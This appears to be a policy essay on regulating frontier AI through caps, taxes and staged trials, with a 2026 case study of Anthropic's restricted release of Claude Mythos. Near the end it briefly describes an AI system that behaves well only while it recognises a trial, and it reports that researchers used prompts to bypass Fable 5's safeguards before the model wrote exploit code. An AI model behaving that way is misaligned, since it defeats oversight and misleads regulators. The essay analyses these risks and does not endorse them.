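Kaplow and Shavell develop Shavell's objection that a tax with a rising rate would work better than a cap. They point out that a cap is itself an extreme tax, charging nothing up to the limit and an unaffordable amount beyond it. A tax equal to the expected harm at each scale would do better. In the last row of the table, this tax would charge 200*q* for another unit, and the developer would choose the right scale in both cases, 0.37 if the model proved more valuable than expected and 0.30 if it proved less valuable.

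Kaplow and Shavell add that setting this tax requires less information than setting the best cap. The regulator has to know the expected harm at each scale, but not how likely the model is to be more or less valuable. They also argue that uncertainty about harm does not favour a quantity limit, contrary to the common view, because the regulator can base the tax on the average of its harm estimates and the developer will still use what it knows about its own costs and revenue.

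The argument is persuasive for a factory whose emissions the state can measure, but it is harder to apply to frontier AI, because a regulator can count tokens but can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. A tax on tokens alone would not increase safety spending. Weitzman describes a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is hard to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed a particular technology. A permit that depends on specific safety measures relies on the same kind of check.

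Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the factors that determine harm are largely unrelated to those that determine the cost of reducing it. This seems reasonable for a pollutant, whose effect on the body doesn't depend on the price of filters, but doubtful for AI, because the same capabilities can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. Suppose a model with the safety programme is 50% more valuable than the regulator expected and also 50% more harmful per unit. The best scale is still 0.7, so the cap is right, while a tax of 30 lets scale rise to 0.8. Kaplow and Shavell accept that such a link changes the best tax schedule, but maintain that an adjusted schedule would still beat a cap.

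*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, a working paper on climate policy, points out that a lasting technological advance shifts the whole marginal damage curve as well as the abatement cost curve. It finds that the relative size of these shifts matters as much as the slopes when choosing between a tax and a cap.

### Limiting deployment without controlling defence

In the running example, the safety programme costs the same at any scale. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a case in which protection has to grow with deployment. The model describes firms that adopt AI, such as banks and hospitals, and not the developers that build it. Each firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, *α*, and how much to spend on cybersecurity, *d*, to maximise

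(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d.

Here *θ* is the capability of the AI and *μ* is how well prepared the firm is to use it. The term *α*²/2 is the rising cost of reorganising work around AI. The fraction *α*/(*α* + *d*) is the probability that an attacker gets in, and *λαθ* is the damage if that happens, where *λ* measures how poorly the firm contains a breach. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act.

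Once security spending is worthwhile, the firm spends √(*λθ*) − 1 on defence for each unit of deployment. The probability of a breach is then 1/√(*λθ*), however widely the firm deploys. If a regulator's cap forces the firm to halve its deployment, the firm halves its defence spending and the probability stays the same. The cap still reduces the damage from a breach, because the breach reaches fewer systems.

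A breach also harms outsiders. Choi sets this harm at *e* times the firm's own loss and compares two regulators. The first controls both deployment and defence, while the second controls deployment and leaves defence to the firm. The second never allows more deployment than the first. It allows less when outsiders are harmed and firms spend on defence, unless both regulators would forbid deployment altogether. The second regulator has to restrict use further because the firm's defence is too weak.

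Choi illustrates this with *θ* and *μ* both set to 2, and ranks industries by IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. For financial services, *λ* is 1.25 and the assumed value of *e* is 1. An unregulated financial firm would choose a deployment of 1.84 on the model's index. A regulator that sets only deployment would allow 0.26, while the formula for full control gives 0.53. Under the 0.26 limit, the firm would cut its defence from 1.07 to 0.15, and the probability of a breach would stay at 63%. For healthcare, where breaches cost more and *e* is 1.5, a regulator that sets only deployment would allow none.

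These figures show how the model behaves and don't estimate what any industry should do. The values of *e* are assumptions, and *λ* reflects only how the industries rank. Unlike the developer in the running example, the firms in the model bear part of the damage, so they have some reason to defend themselves.

Choi calls deployment caps "fallback instruments", for use when policy can't improve a firm's defences directly. Choi prefers rules that allow wider deployment in return for specific protections, such as limiting each system to the data its task requires, separating networks so that an intruder can't move between them, and logging what authority each system has. A general order to spend more on security might lead a firm to buy more monitoring without limiting how far a breach can spread.

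### Where the freed compute goes

When a cap on use binds, the developer has chips it can't use to serve more customers. It may already have agreed to pay for them for several years, so it can't hand them back. It can rent them out, leave them idle or use them for research. Before the cap, using a chip for research meant giving up the revenue it could have earned from customers. Under a binding cap, the developer gives up only what it could get by renting out the chip. So although the cap lowers the reward for building a better model, it also makes the research cheaper. In the running example the reward falls by only 9%, so the developer could easily end up doing more research.

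The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes nearly the opposite of a deployment cap. The project, which forecasts AI development and drafts policy for it, worries mainly that AI systems will automate AI research and improve so fast that people lose control of them. On this view, it is safer for a company to use its chips to serve customers than to do research internally. One option in the proposal would require a frontier developer to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause in frontier training.

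Serving customers also lets companies keep earning revenue, which makes the slowdown easier to accept. The requirement to publish safety research discourages companies from using their safety allowance for capability work, because they would use up their own allowance on results that every competitor could use. A regulator would struggle to tell safety work from capability work, since much research improves both. But publication can make the research less useful, because a company may not want to run its newest methods in experiments that others will see. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to about 25% once the arrangement worked.

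Auditors with the access of a senior employee would check how the company used its chips. They would also have to prevent research from being passed off as customer use. An outside firm could buy access as a customer, use the model to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to buy such data or train on those records.

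The AI Futures Project concedes that fixed shares slow progress most at relatively low capability levels, when extra time is worth less than it would be later. It would prefer a cap on each company's assessed risk, but thinks this would need more preparation and be easier for companies or governments to manipulate.

#### Gan's three-way split

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The probability of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the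 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats them as assumptions, not estimates.

A regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much value customers lose. In the main case, it allows them to lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. If the developer moves a constant share of compute from customers to safety research, the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%, the share for safety research rises to 14.8%, and the probability of a catastrophe falls to 58%. If the developer does most of the safety research early, the probability falls to 51%, because the knowledge gained reduces all later risk. Also allowing cuts in capability research lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point. When the risk starts at 25%, early safety research reduces it to 14%.

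A deployment cap could cut the customers' share of compute by the same amount without sending the freed compute to safety research. Gan doesn't report what happens if that compute goes to capability research instead, but the effect can be approximated from the model's equations.

| Use of the compute taken from customers | Probability of catastrophe | Time until AI outperforms top experts |
|---|---|---|
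| Safety research, at a constant share | 58% | 18 months |
| None, chips stand idle | 75% | 18 months |
| Capability research | about 77% | about 17 months |

Customers lose the same amount of computing in each row. In this model, a cap with no rule for the freed compute could therefore take a good deal of computing away from customers and slightly increase the danger.

Taking the extra safety compute from capability research, rather than from customers, delays the finished system and so delays giving customers the chips that research no longer needs. Gan finds this delay worth accepting if customers could use less than 63.5% of the developer's compute once the system is finished. Above that threshold, the extra safety compute should come from customers. The threshold rises as the permitted sacrifice grows, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left.

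The threshold also depends on how much compute research already uses. When research uses more than 64%, a small cut delays progress so little that it is better to take safety compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use later. Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. Gan still concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because customers already want more compute than they can get.

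The model makes strong assumptions about safety research. Safety learning continues at half its normal rate without any dedicated compute, and additional compute brings diminishing returns. In the main case, safety work doesn't speed up capability research. The model includes only one developer, which has no aims of its own and so doesn't try to evade the rules. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, so the model can't show whether a cap would lead a developer to buy fewer chips.

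Risk in Gan's model also doesn't depend on how much customers use the AI. The running example instead assumes that all the harm comes from use. A regulator concerned about both kinds of risk would find that a deployment cap conflicts with a minimum share of compute for customers. If customers now use 45% of a developer's compute and a cap keeps them at that amount, the developer can raise their share to 70% only by idling or giving up about 36% of its chips.

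## Caps that rise as evidence comes in

A regulator that sets one cap for a model's whole life has to guess in advance how dangerous the model is. In the running example, a permit for a scale of 0.7 is worth granting only if the safety measures are at least about two-thirds likely to work. Suppose the regulator puts the chance at one half. Expected harm is then 65*q*, and the 0.7 permit would lower welfare by 8. Even the best single permit, for a scale of 0.35, would lower welfare by 1.9 after the cost of the measures, so the regulator should refuse to grant any permit.

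The answer changes if the developer starts small. Suppose it serves customers at a scale of 0.1 for the first tenth of the model's commercial life, and this trial shows whether the measures work. The regulator then raises the cap to 0.7 if they work and withdraws the model if they don't.

| Rule | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| No release | 0 |
| Scale of 0.7 from the start | −8 |
| Scale of 0.35 from the start | −1.9 |
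| Trial at 0.1, then 0.7 or withdrawal | 3.3 |

The trial exposes outsiders to an expected harm of only 0.65. Unlike a fixed cap, it also gives the developer a reason to spend the 8 on the measures. A developer that assigns the same odds as the regulator expects a profit of 13.4 if it takes the measures. Without them, it earns about 1 before the trial reveals that it skipped them.

### Early signs and reversible release

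The gain of 3.3 depends on the trial detecting failures. It disappears if the regulator either approves 30% of the models whose measures have failed or withdraws 30% of the models whose measures work.

A small trial is unlikely to produce a catastrophe even if the safety measures have failed. At a tenth of full scale for a tenth of the model's life, the chance is 0.02% if the measures have failed and 0.006% if they work, so a trial without a catastrophe raises the regulator's confidence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The regulator therefore needs evidence from smaller events that share a cause with the catastrophe, such as blocked attacks or minor breaches. If these were 100,000 times as common, the regulator could expect about 20 in a trial where the measures had failed and 6 in one where they worked, which is enough to tell the two apart most of the time. Kinds of harm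 differ in whether they have such warning signs and whether the signs stay in proportion to the real danger.

The developer must also be able to withdraw a model that fails. If existing customers keep using the failed model but nobody else can get it, it stays at a scale of 0.1 and welfare falls by only 0.2. But if someone copies the weights during the trial and the model spreads to full scale, welfare falls by 22.5, and the trial was a serious mistake. A small release is therefore reversible enough when the developer keeps control of the weights, even if some early customers are hard to cut off.

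### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a rule of this kind from a two-period model, with a short run and a long run. One developer can release an AI system to some or all of *N* households in each period. As before, external harm is proportional to use, and the developer is at least as optimistic about it as society is. If µ households use the system in the first period, everyone learns more about the harm with probability (µ/κ)ᵅ, where κ is the number of users at which learning is certain and α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to a larger trial diminish.

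When α is 0.5, a trial on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of being informative, and a trial on 25% of κ has a 50% chance. Using 25 times as many users makes the trial only five times as likely to be informative, which is the mathematical reason for keeping trials small. As α approaches 0, a handful of users is enough for an informative trial.

A trial is needed only when society expects each user to do more harm than good, because otherwise the regulator would permit full release at once. Each trial user therefore adds an expected net loss, which the regulator weighs against the value of knowing the trial's result. Let *r* be that value divided by the expected net loss from exposing all κ users. When α is 0.5, the best trial includes a fraction *r*²/4 of the κ users.

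| Value of the result relative to the cost of exposing κ users (*r*) | Best trial, as a share of κ | Chance of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% |

Under the rule, the regulator makes one decision in each period. At the start, it permits full release if a user's gain *v* is at least (*N* + χ)*e*, the expected harm to all households and to the developer. Otherwise, it permits only a trial of the best size. After the trial, it repeats the comparison with the updated estimate of harm and either lifts the cap or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the trial produced no new information, the estimate doesn't change and the regulator still refuses full release.

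The regulator can do all this without knowing what the developer believes. A developer's own *r* is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm to outsiders and expects better news from the trial. Every developer, however optimistic, therefore wants a larger trial than the regulator allows and runs one of exactly the permitted size. Likewise, in the second period, any developer is willing to release whatever the regulator approves.

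This argument relies on developers never being more pessimistic than society, because a cap can't make a worried developer run a larger trial than it wants. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed cost of running a trial. They note that with that cost included, some systems would get neither a trial nor a release.

### Taxes when beliefs differ

In the same model, a tax on realised harm works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller tax bill than society does and releases too much. A developer that is certain its system is harmless ignores the tax.

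A tax on expected harm, set in advance from the regulator's estimates, avoids this because the developer pays it regardless of its own beliefs. The tax corrects the cost side of the trial decision, but it doesn't stop the developer from overestimating the chance of a good result. Suppose society thinks a trial has a 20% chance of clearing the system and the developer thinks 60%. The developer then values the trial three times as highly, and with α at 0.5 it wants a trial nine times as large, testing on 9% of κ where society would test on 1%.

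The regulator could add another tax to offset the developer's excess optimism, but the right size depends on what the developer believes. If the regulator asks, the developer will understate its optimism to lower its tax. The harm the developer itself suffers creates a similar but smaller problem, which disappears when χ is 0. The best the regulator can do with a single rate per user is to set it for the average developer, which makes some trials too large and others too small.

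A per-user tax falls short of a cap only during the trial. Afterwards it does just as well, because the regulator can set it at zero if society should have the system and at the full price if it shouldn't. Guerreiro and colleagues concede that a tax schedule with a sudden jump would have the same effect as their rule if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the trial was the wrong size. Such a tax is effectively a cap, much as Kaplow and Shavell described.

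The economist Joshua Gans (2024) views price instruments more favourably in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. He models two competing technological paths, either of which may prove harmful. Liability outperforms restrictions set in advance in many of the scenarios. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, unrestricted taxes set in advance reach the social optimum.

The two results differ because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers hold beliefs about harm that differ from the regulator's and that the regulator can't observe. If the regulator can observe those beliefs, taxes set in advance also reach the optimum in their model.

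Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100. The survey shows that informed people disagree widely about AI risk, but not that developers are systematically more optimistic than regulators. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for harm after it occurs works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

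### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The case for a trial assumes that society learns about harm from use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes instead that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In its multi-sector model, the best path of adoption starts slowly and speeds up. If damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, adoption should be slower when progress is faster, because a more productive technology does more damage if it turns out badly. The practical reason for delay, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, is that society can switch back more easily before many industries depend on the technology.

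Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI proves harmful, a damage *d* that exceeds *b*. The regulator puts the chance that AI is harmful at µ. Under learning by doing, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, ranging from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. The longer AI is in use without visible damage, the safer it looks.

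When adoption is reversible, a regulator should allow full adoption if µ, the chance of harm, is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), and no adoption otherwise. Here δ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the payoffs it gives.) With *b* at 1, *d* at 2 and δ at 0.9, the cutoff is about 66%, compared with 50% without learning. At a 60% chance of harm, the regulator should accept an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, because what it learns is worth 0.36 in the second.

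The table uses the same numbers for both kinds of learning. For learning with time, it assumes that everyone knows the truth by the second period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | How society learns | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | By use | 100% | 78% |
| 40% | With time | 100% | 0 |
| 60% | By use | 100% | 0 |
| 60% | With time | 0 | 0 |

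Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman more about facts than about policy. If adoption is irreversible and the risks become clear with time alone, even a fairly optimistic regulator should wait. If adoption is reversible and the risks become clear only through use, even a moderately pessimistic regulator should allow it.

The right assumption depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen. But misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument.

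Neither assumption by itself produces a small trial followed by a larger release. In Gans's model, when adoption is reversible, the regulator chooses either full release or none, because the last user provides as much information as the first. Guerreiro and colleagues get a small trial because they assume diminishing returns, with the first users providing the most information. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing development. That advice also depends on diminishing returns, or on adoption being hard to reverse. The case for a low opening cap is therefore strongest for harms that a few thousand users would reveal.

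### The adaptive sandbox

In the models so far, the developer and the regulator see the same evidence. In practice, a developer usually sees more because it has the logs, failed experiments and internal tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer is learning or how much risk the developer is willing to take.

In their model, a firm keeps raising the level of a technology, which can represent research or deployment. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a higher level increases the benefit or harm. Along the way, the firm learns at least as much as the regulator, and it is less risk-averse. No one can undo a level once it is reached, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a technology can be fully withdrawn.

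The proposed adaptive sandbox lets a firm expand untaxed up to a limit and bars it from going further. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It raises the limit after good news and lowers it after bad news, though lowering it can only prevent further expansion.

#### Why the limit is hard

Suppose the regulator wants to be 90% sure that the technology is beneficial before the next expansion, while the firm is content with 70%. Both start at 60%. The firm then passes a stage at which a harmful technology would have caused an incident half the time, and no incident occurs. Its confidence rises to 75%, so it wants to expand, while a regulator with the same information would want to stop.

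Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". It arises when harm is rare and extreme, because each month without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident. To reach 90%, the firm would have to pass a stage that would expose a harmful technology five times in six. The regulator can't distinguish a firm at 75% from one at 95%, since both want to expand and claim to have good reasons. A finite tax would let through any firm hopeful enough to pay it, including weakly optimistic ones. The hard limit stops every firm until the regulator has evidence of its own.

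The drawback of this protection is that a firm with excellent private evidence also has to wait. Asking firms to report what they believe doesn't improve the guarantee. Without a hard limit, however, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if harm grows faster than benefit as the technology reaches higher levels. In that worst case, some learning is more dangerous than none because it gives the firm just enough confidence to continue.

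#### Robust, dominant and time-consistent

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove three properties. A rule is robust if it gives the regulator the highest worst-case payoff across everything the firm might learn and every appetite for risk that the model allows. Many rules are robust, including some that pay the firm to expand up to the limit.

The sandbox is also dominant among the robust rules that don't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalising expansion, meaning that it does at least as well as any of the others, and sometimes better, whatever the firm learns and however much risk it tolerates. This is because a firm that tolerates more risk than the regulator will stop below the limit only if its private evidence is bad, in which case the regulator would want to stop too. A subsidy for expansion would weaken that signal, since some firms with bad evidence would continue for the money.

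The rule is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has reason to replace it halfway through. A firm can't win a looser limit by stopping early on purpose, because the regulator would infer that the technology has already gone far enough. When a firm presses against the limit, the regulator still can't rule out that the firm is only weakly optimistic, so it has reason to keep the limit. If the technology has a finite number of levels, no other robust rule is time-consistent.

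The proofs cover scale but not safety spending. In the model, a technology is beneficial or harmful from the start, and the firm can't pay to make it safer. So the sandbox doesn't solve the earlier problem that a generous allowance without evidence removes the developer's reason to spend the 8 on safety.

The two-stage rule suits a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that nothing can be undone better fits a model with published weights, where the regulator has to make its decision before release.

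### Promises about risk and promises about dates

Developers plan data centres years ahead, so they want to know when a cap will rise. A regulator that sets the date in advance takes the risk that the evidence or the safety work will not be ready by then. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) studies this problem for limits on risk and delay rather than on deployed scale. The regulator promises that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. It makes both promises before it knows how productive safety research is.

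The scenario keeps the 18 months of development and the 75% probability of catastrophe that Gan assumed for the three-way split. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments, and with all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months and all 5.8 take about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

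Gan also constructs a policy that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power quadruples in those 12 months, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. At 69% productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity matched the fitted value, 7.5 months of safety research would be enough and the loss would fall to 4.1%.

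Gan again assumes that the developer complies, but the same reasoning applies to a deployment cap. If the cap rises on a fixed schedule, the risk depends on how the safety work turns out. Raising it only as evidence comes in limits the risk but can delay the increases. A regulator can promise both fixed dates and limited risk only if it already has good grounds to expect a minimum rate of progress on safety.

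Evidence can also become outdated. In Gan's scenario, if safety knowledge keeps its value, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, and half of the early knowledge stops applying to them, the best time to begin the pause moves to the tenth month. Trials have the same problem, because a good result for this year's model may be weak evidence about next year's.

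### When a trial gives the wrong answer

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus an error that averages zero. This assumption fails for slow harms, because their early effects consistently understate the long-run harm. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is harmful, and a trial finds no harm. If the trial had a 90% chance of detecting the harm, the chance that the model is harmful falls to about 6%. If the harm takes years to appear and the trial had only a 5% chance of detecting it, the chance is still about 39%. A regulator that confuses the two cases will lift the cap with almost no new evidence that the model is safe.

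The loss of human expertise that Catalini, Hui and Wu feared is one of these slow harms. Another is the possible weakening of memory and independent thinking among people who rely on chatbots, which Guerreiro and colleagues give as an example of harm that users overlook. Users who don't notice the damage keep paying full price, so the regulator can't detect it from revenue either. For such harms, a longer trial helps more than a larger one, and the regulator may have to keep measuring long after it has raised the cap.

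A trial also relies on the AI system behaving the same way afterwards. If a system could recognise a trial and behaved well only while it lasted, a clean result would be uninformative however many users took part. In the formula (µ/κ)ᵅ, by contrast, more users always improve the chance of learning until it reaches certainty. Limited release has an advantage over laboratory testing here, because ordinary customers doing ordinary work give the system fewer clues that it is on trial. But a system could still behave well until it gained greater access or met a task that never came up in the trial. The economic models leave this possibility out.

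The developer's behaviour can change as well. It can assign its best engineers to watch 10,000 customers and catch problems by hand, but be unable to do the same for 10 million. The regulator would have to require that the trial use only safeguards the developer can maintain at the next scale.

Trial users may also differ from the public. Developers and regulators both prefer to start with vetted organisations, which are the least likely customers to commit fraud or build a weapon. Even a random sample can miss rare people. If one person in 100,000 would misuse the model seriously, a trial on 1,000 random users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a trial on 10,000 has about a 10% chance. A release to a million is almost certain to include one. For rare misuse, the amount learned from a small trial is nearly proportional to its size, as in Gans's model, so the advantage of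 starting small mostly disappears. Paying experts to attack the model would find the weaknesses these people would exploit, with less exposure.

When harm grows faster than use, a regulator can underestimate the harm at full scale by extrapolating from a small deployment. Suppose the rate of harm is 100*q*², where *q* is the scale of deployment and full scale is 1. At a scale of 0.1, the rate is 1. A regulator that assumes harm is proportional to scale would predict a rate of 10 at full scale, but the actual rate would be 100. Raising the cap in steps reduces this error. At a scale of 0.2, the regulator would observe a rate of 4 instead of the predicted 2, and would see that harm is growing faster than use while deployment is still limited.

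#### Pressure to raise the limit

Even an accurate trial is useless if the regulator approves the model whatever the result. In the running example, giving in to 30% of the developers whose measures have failed is enough to cancel the gain from the trial. If the regulator gives in to more than about 61% of them, a developer earns more by not spending the 8.

The proof of time-consistency shows that a regulator acting in society's interests has no reason to abandon the limit, but it doesn't cover a regulator that wants the industry's approval. Guerreiro and colleagues list regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves, as a significant risk. Experience with sandboxes for financial technology gives this concern some support. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review of the sandboxes' first ten years by Allen (2025), which reports that regulators became "cheerleaders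 and sponsors" of the firms they had admitted, and that harmful products such as predatory loans spread. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, these regulators were subsidising expansion inside the limit, which discourages firms from stopping when their own evidence turns unfavourable.

The pressure also grows with each increase. Withdrawing the model at a scale of 0.1 would cost the developer 9.5 in revenue over the model's life, while withdrawing it at 0.7 would cost 45.5 and disrupt many more customers. It is therefore easier for a regulator to demand stronger evidence before each increase, when refusal still causes little loss or disruption, than to reverse the increase later. The regulator could also make each permit expire unless the developer produces new evidence, so that the cap falls by default.

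## Scale limits in practice

In 2026, several frontier models were released in stages or temporarily withdrawn from sale. Most of these limits restricted access to listed users and set no ceiling on tokens, copies or computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI chose some, the US government requested one, and the US Commerce Department imposed another. Regulators in aviation, banking and car safety have used limits on quantity for longer, and their experience helps show what a deployment cap could and couldn't do.

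### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic restricted the model because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same ability, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

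The restriction limited who could use the model but still allowed heavy use. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits. At the price it set for later use, $125 per million output tokens, the full amount would pay for 800 billion output tokens.

Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, based on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing further participants with the government (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

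A month later, Anthropic announced a larger expansion of the programme than the one the White House had opposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the government and others. Many were in sectors the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

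By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. It also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, a thousand times the number it had given access. On 6 October, it opened a wider programme with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply.

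### How long a head start should last

The two-stage rule and the adaptive sandbox keep a release small so that society can learn how harmful a model is. Glasswing was instead meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. A restriction can achieve that even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long such a head start should last. In the paper's model, a developer gives a new AI model to defenders immediately and to attackers after a chosen number of week-long rounds. The developer can also release the AI model to both sides at once, or withhold it from both for all 48 rounds.

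The two sides race over each of up to three software flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. All users then install the patch gradually over nine rounds, a figure based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or take a shipped patch apart to see what it repairs. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. Once an exploit is ready, each round of attack does one unit of damage, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch.

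A step that succeeds with probability *κ* in each round takes 1/*κ* rounds on average. With Mythos Preview, an attacker finds a flaw with probability 0.31 and builds an exploit with probability 0.26, so the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds on average. The table applies the study's success rates to a single flaw and leaves out attackers who reverse-engineer patches.

| Who has which model | Attacker's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to a shipped patch |
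|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds |

A public release speeds up both sides but doubles the attacker's lead, from 1.5 rounds to 3.1. If only the defender has the new model, the defender usually finishes first.

The full model gives a similar result. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.79 units to 13.22. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 reduces the losses to 9.47. With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 units per round, the best head start is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, it reduces the defender's losses by 3.48 units, while the delay costs the developer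 1.2. With one flaw, the best head start is about half as long.

The argument for some head start is much stronger than the argument for 168 days. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period. For Mythos Preview, some head start was best at every cost they tried, but the best length varied with the cost.

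The success rates are also uncertain. They were estimated from benchmark results by five simulated experts, all played by the AI model GPT-5.1. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates by as much as these experts disagreed, a head start remained the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of cases and for earlier model releases in 80% to 87%. But the simulated experts may share the model's mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

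In the model, every defender also has the new AI and no attacker does. Under Glasswing, most defenders had to wait for access, and a single leak could have ended the head start. Even without a leak, the head start was temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic itself released a safeguarded next-generation model to the public.

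The developer in the study counts the defender's losses in full when it chooses how long the head start lasts. A real developer bears only part of those losses, so it may end the head start too early, as Landolt and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator could correct this by setting a minimum period of restricted access. This would first limit who uses the model, and only later how much they use it.

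### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release such cyber capabilities generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either.

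On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone within hours.

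The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers used prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

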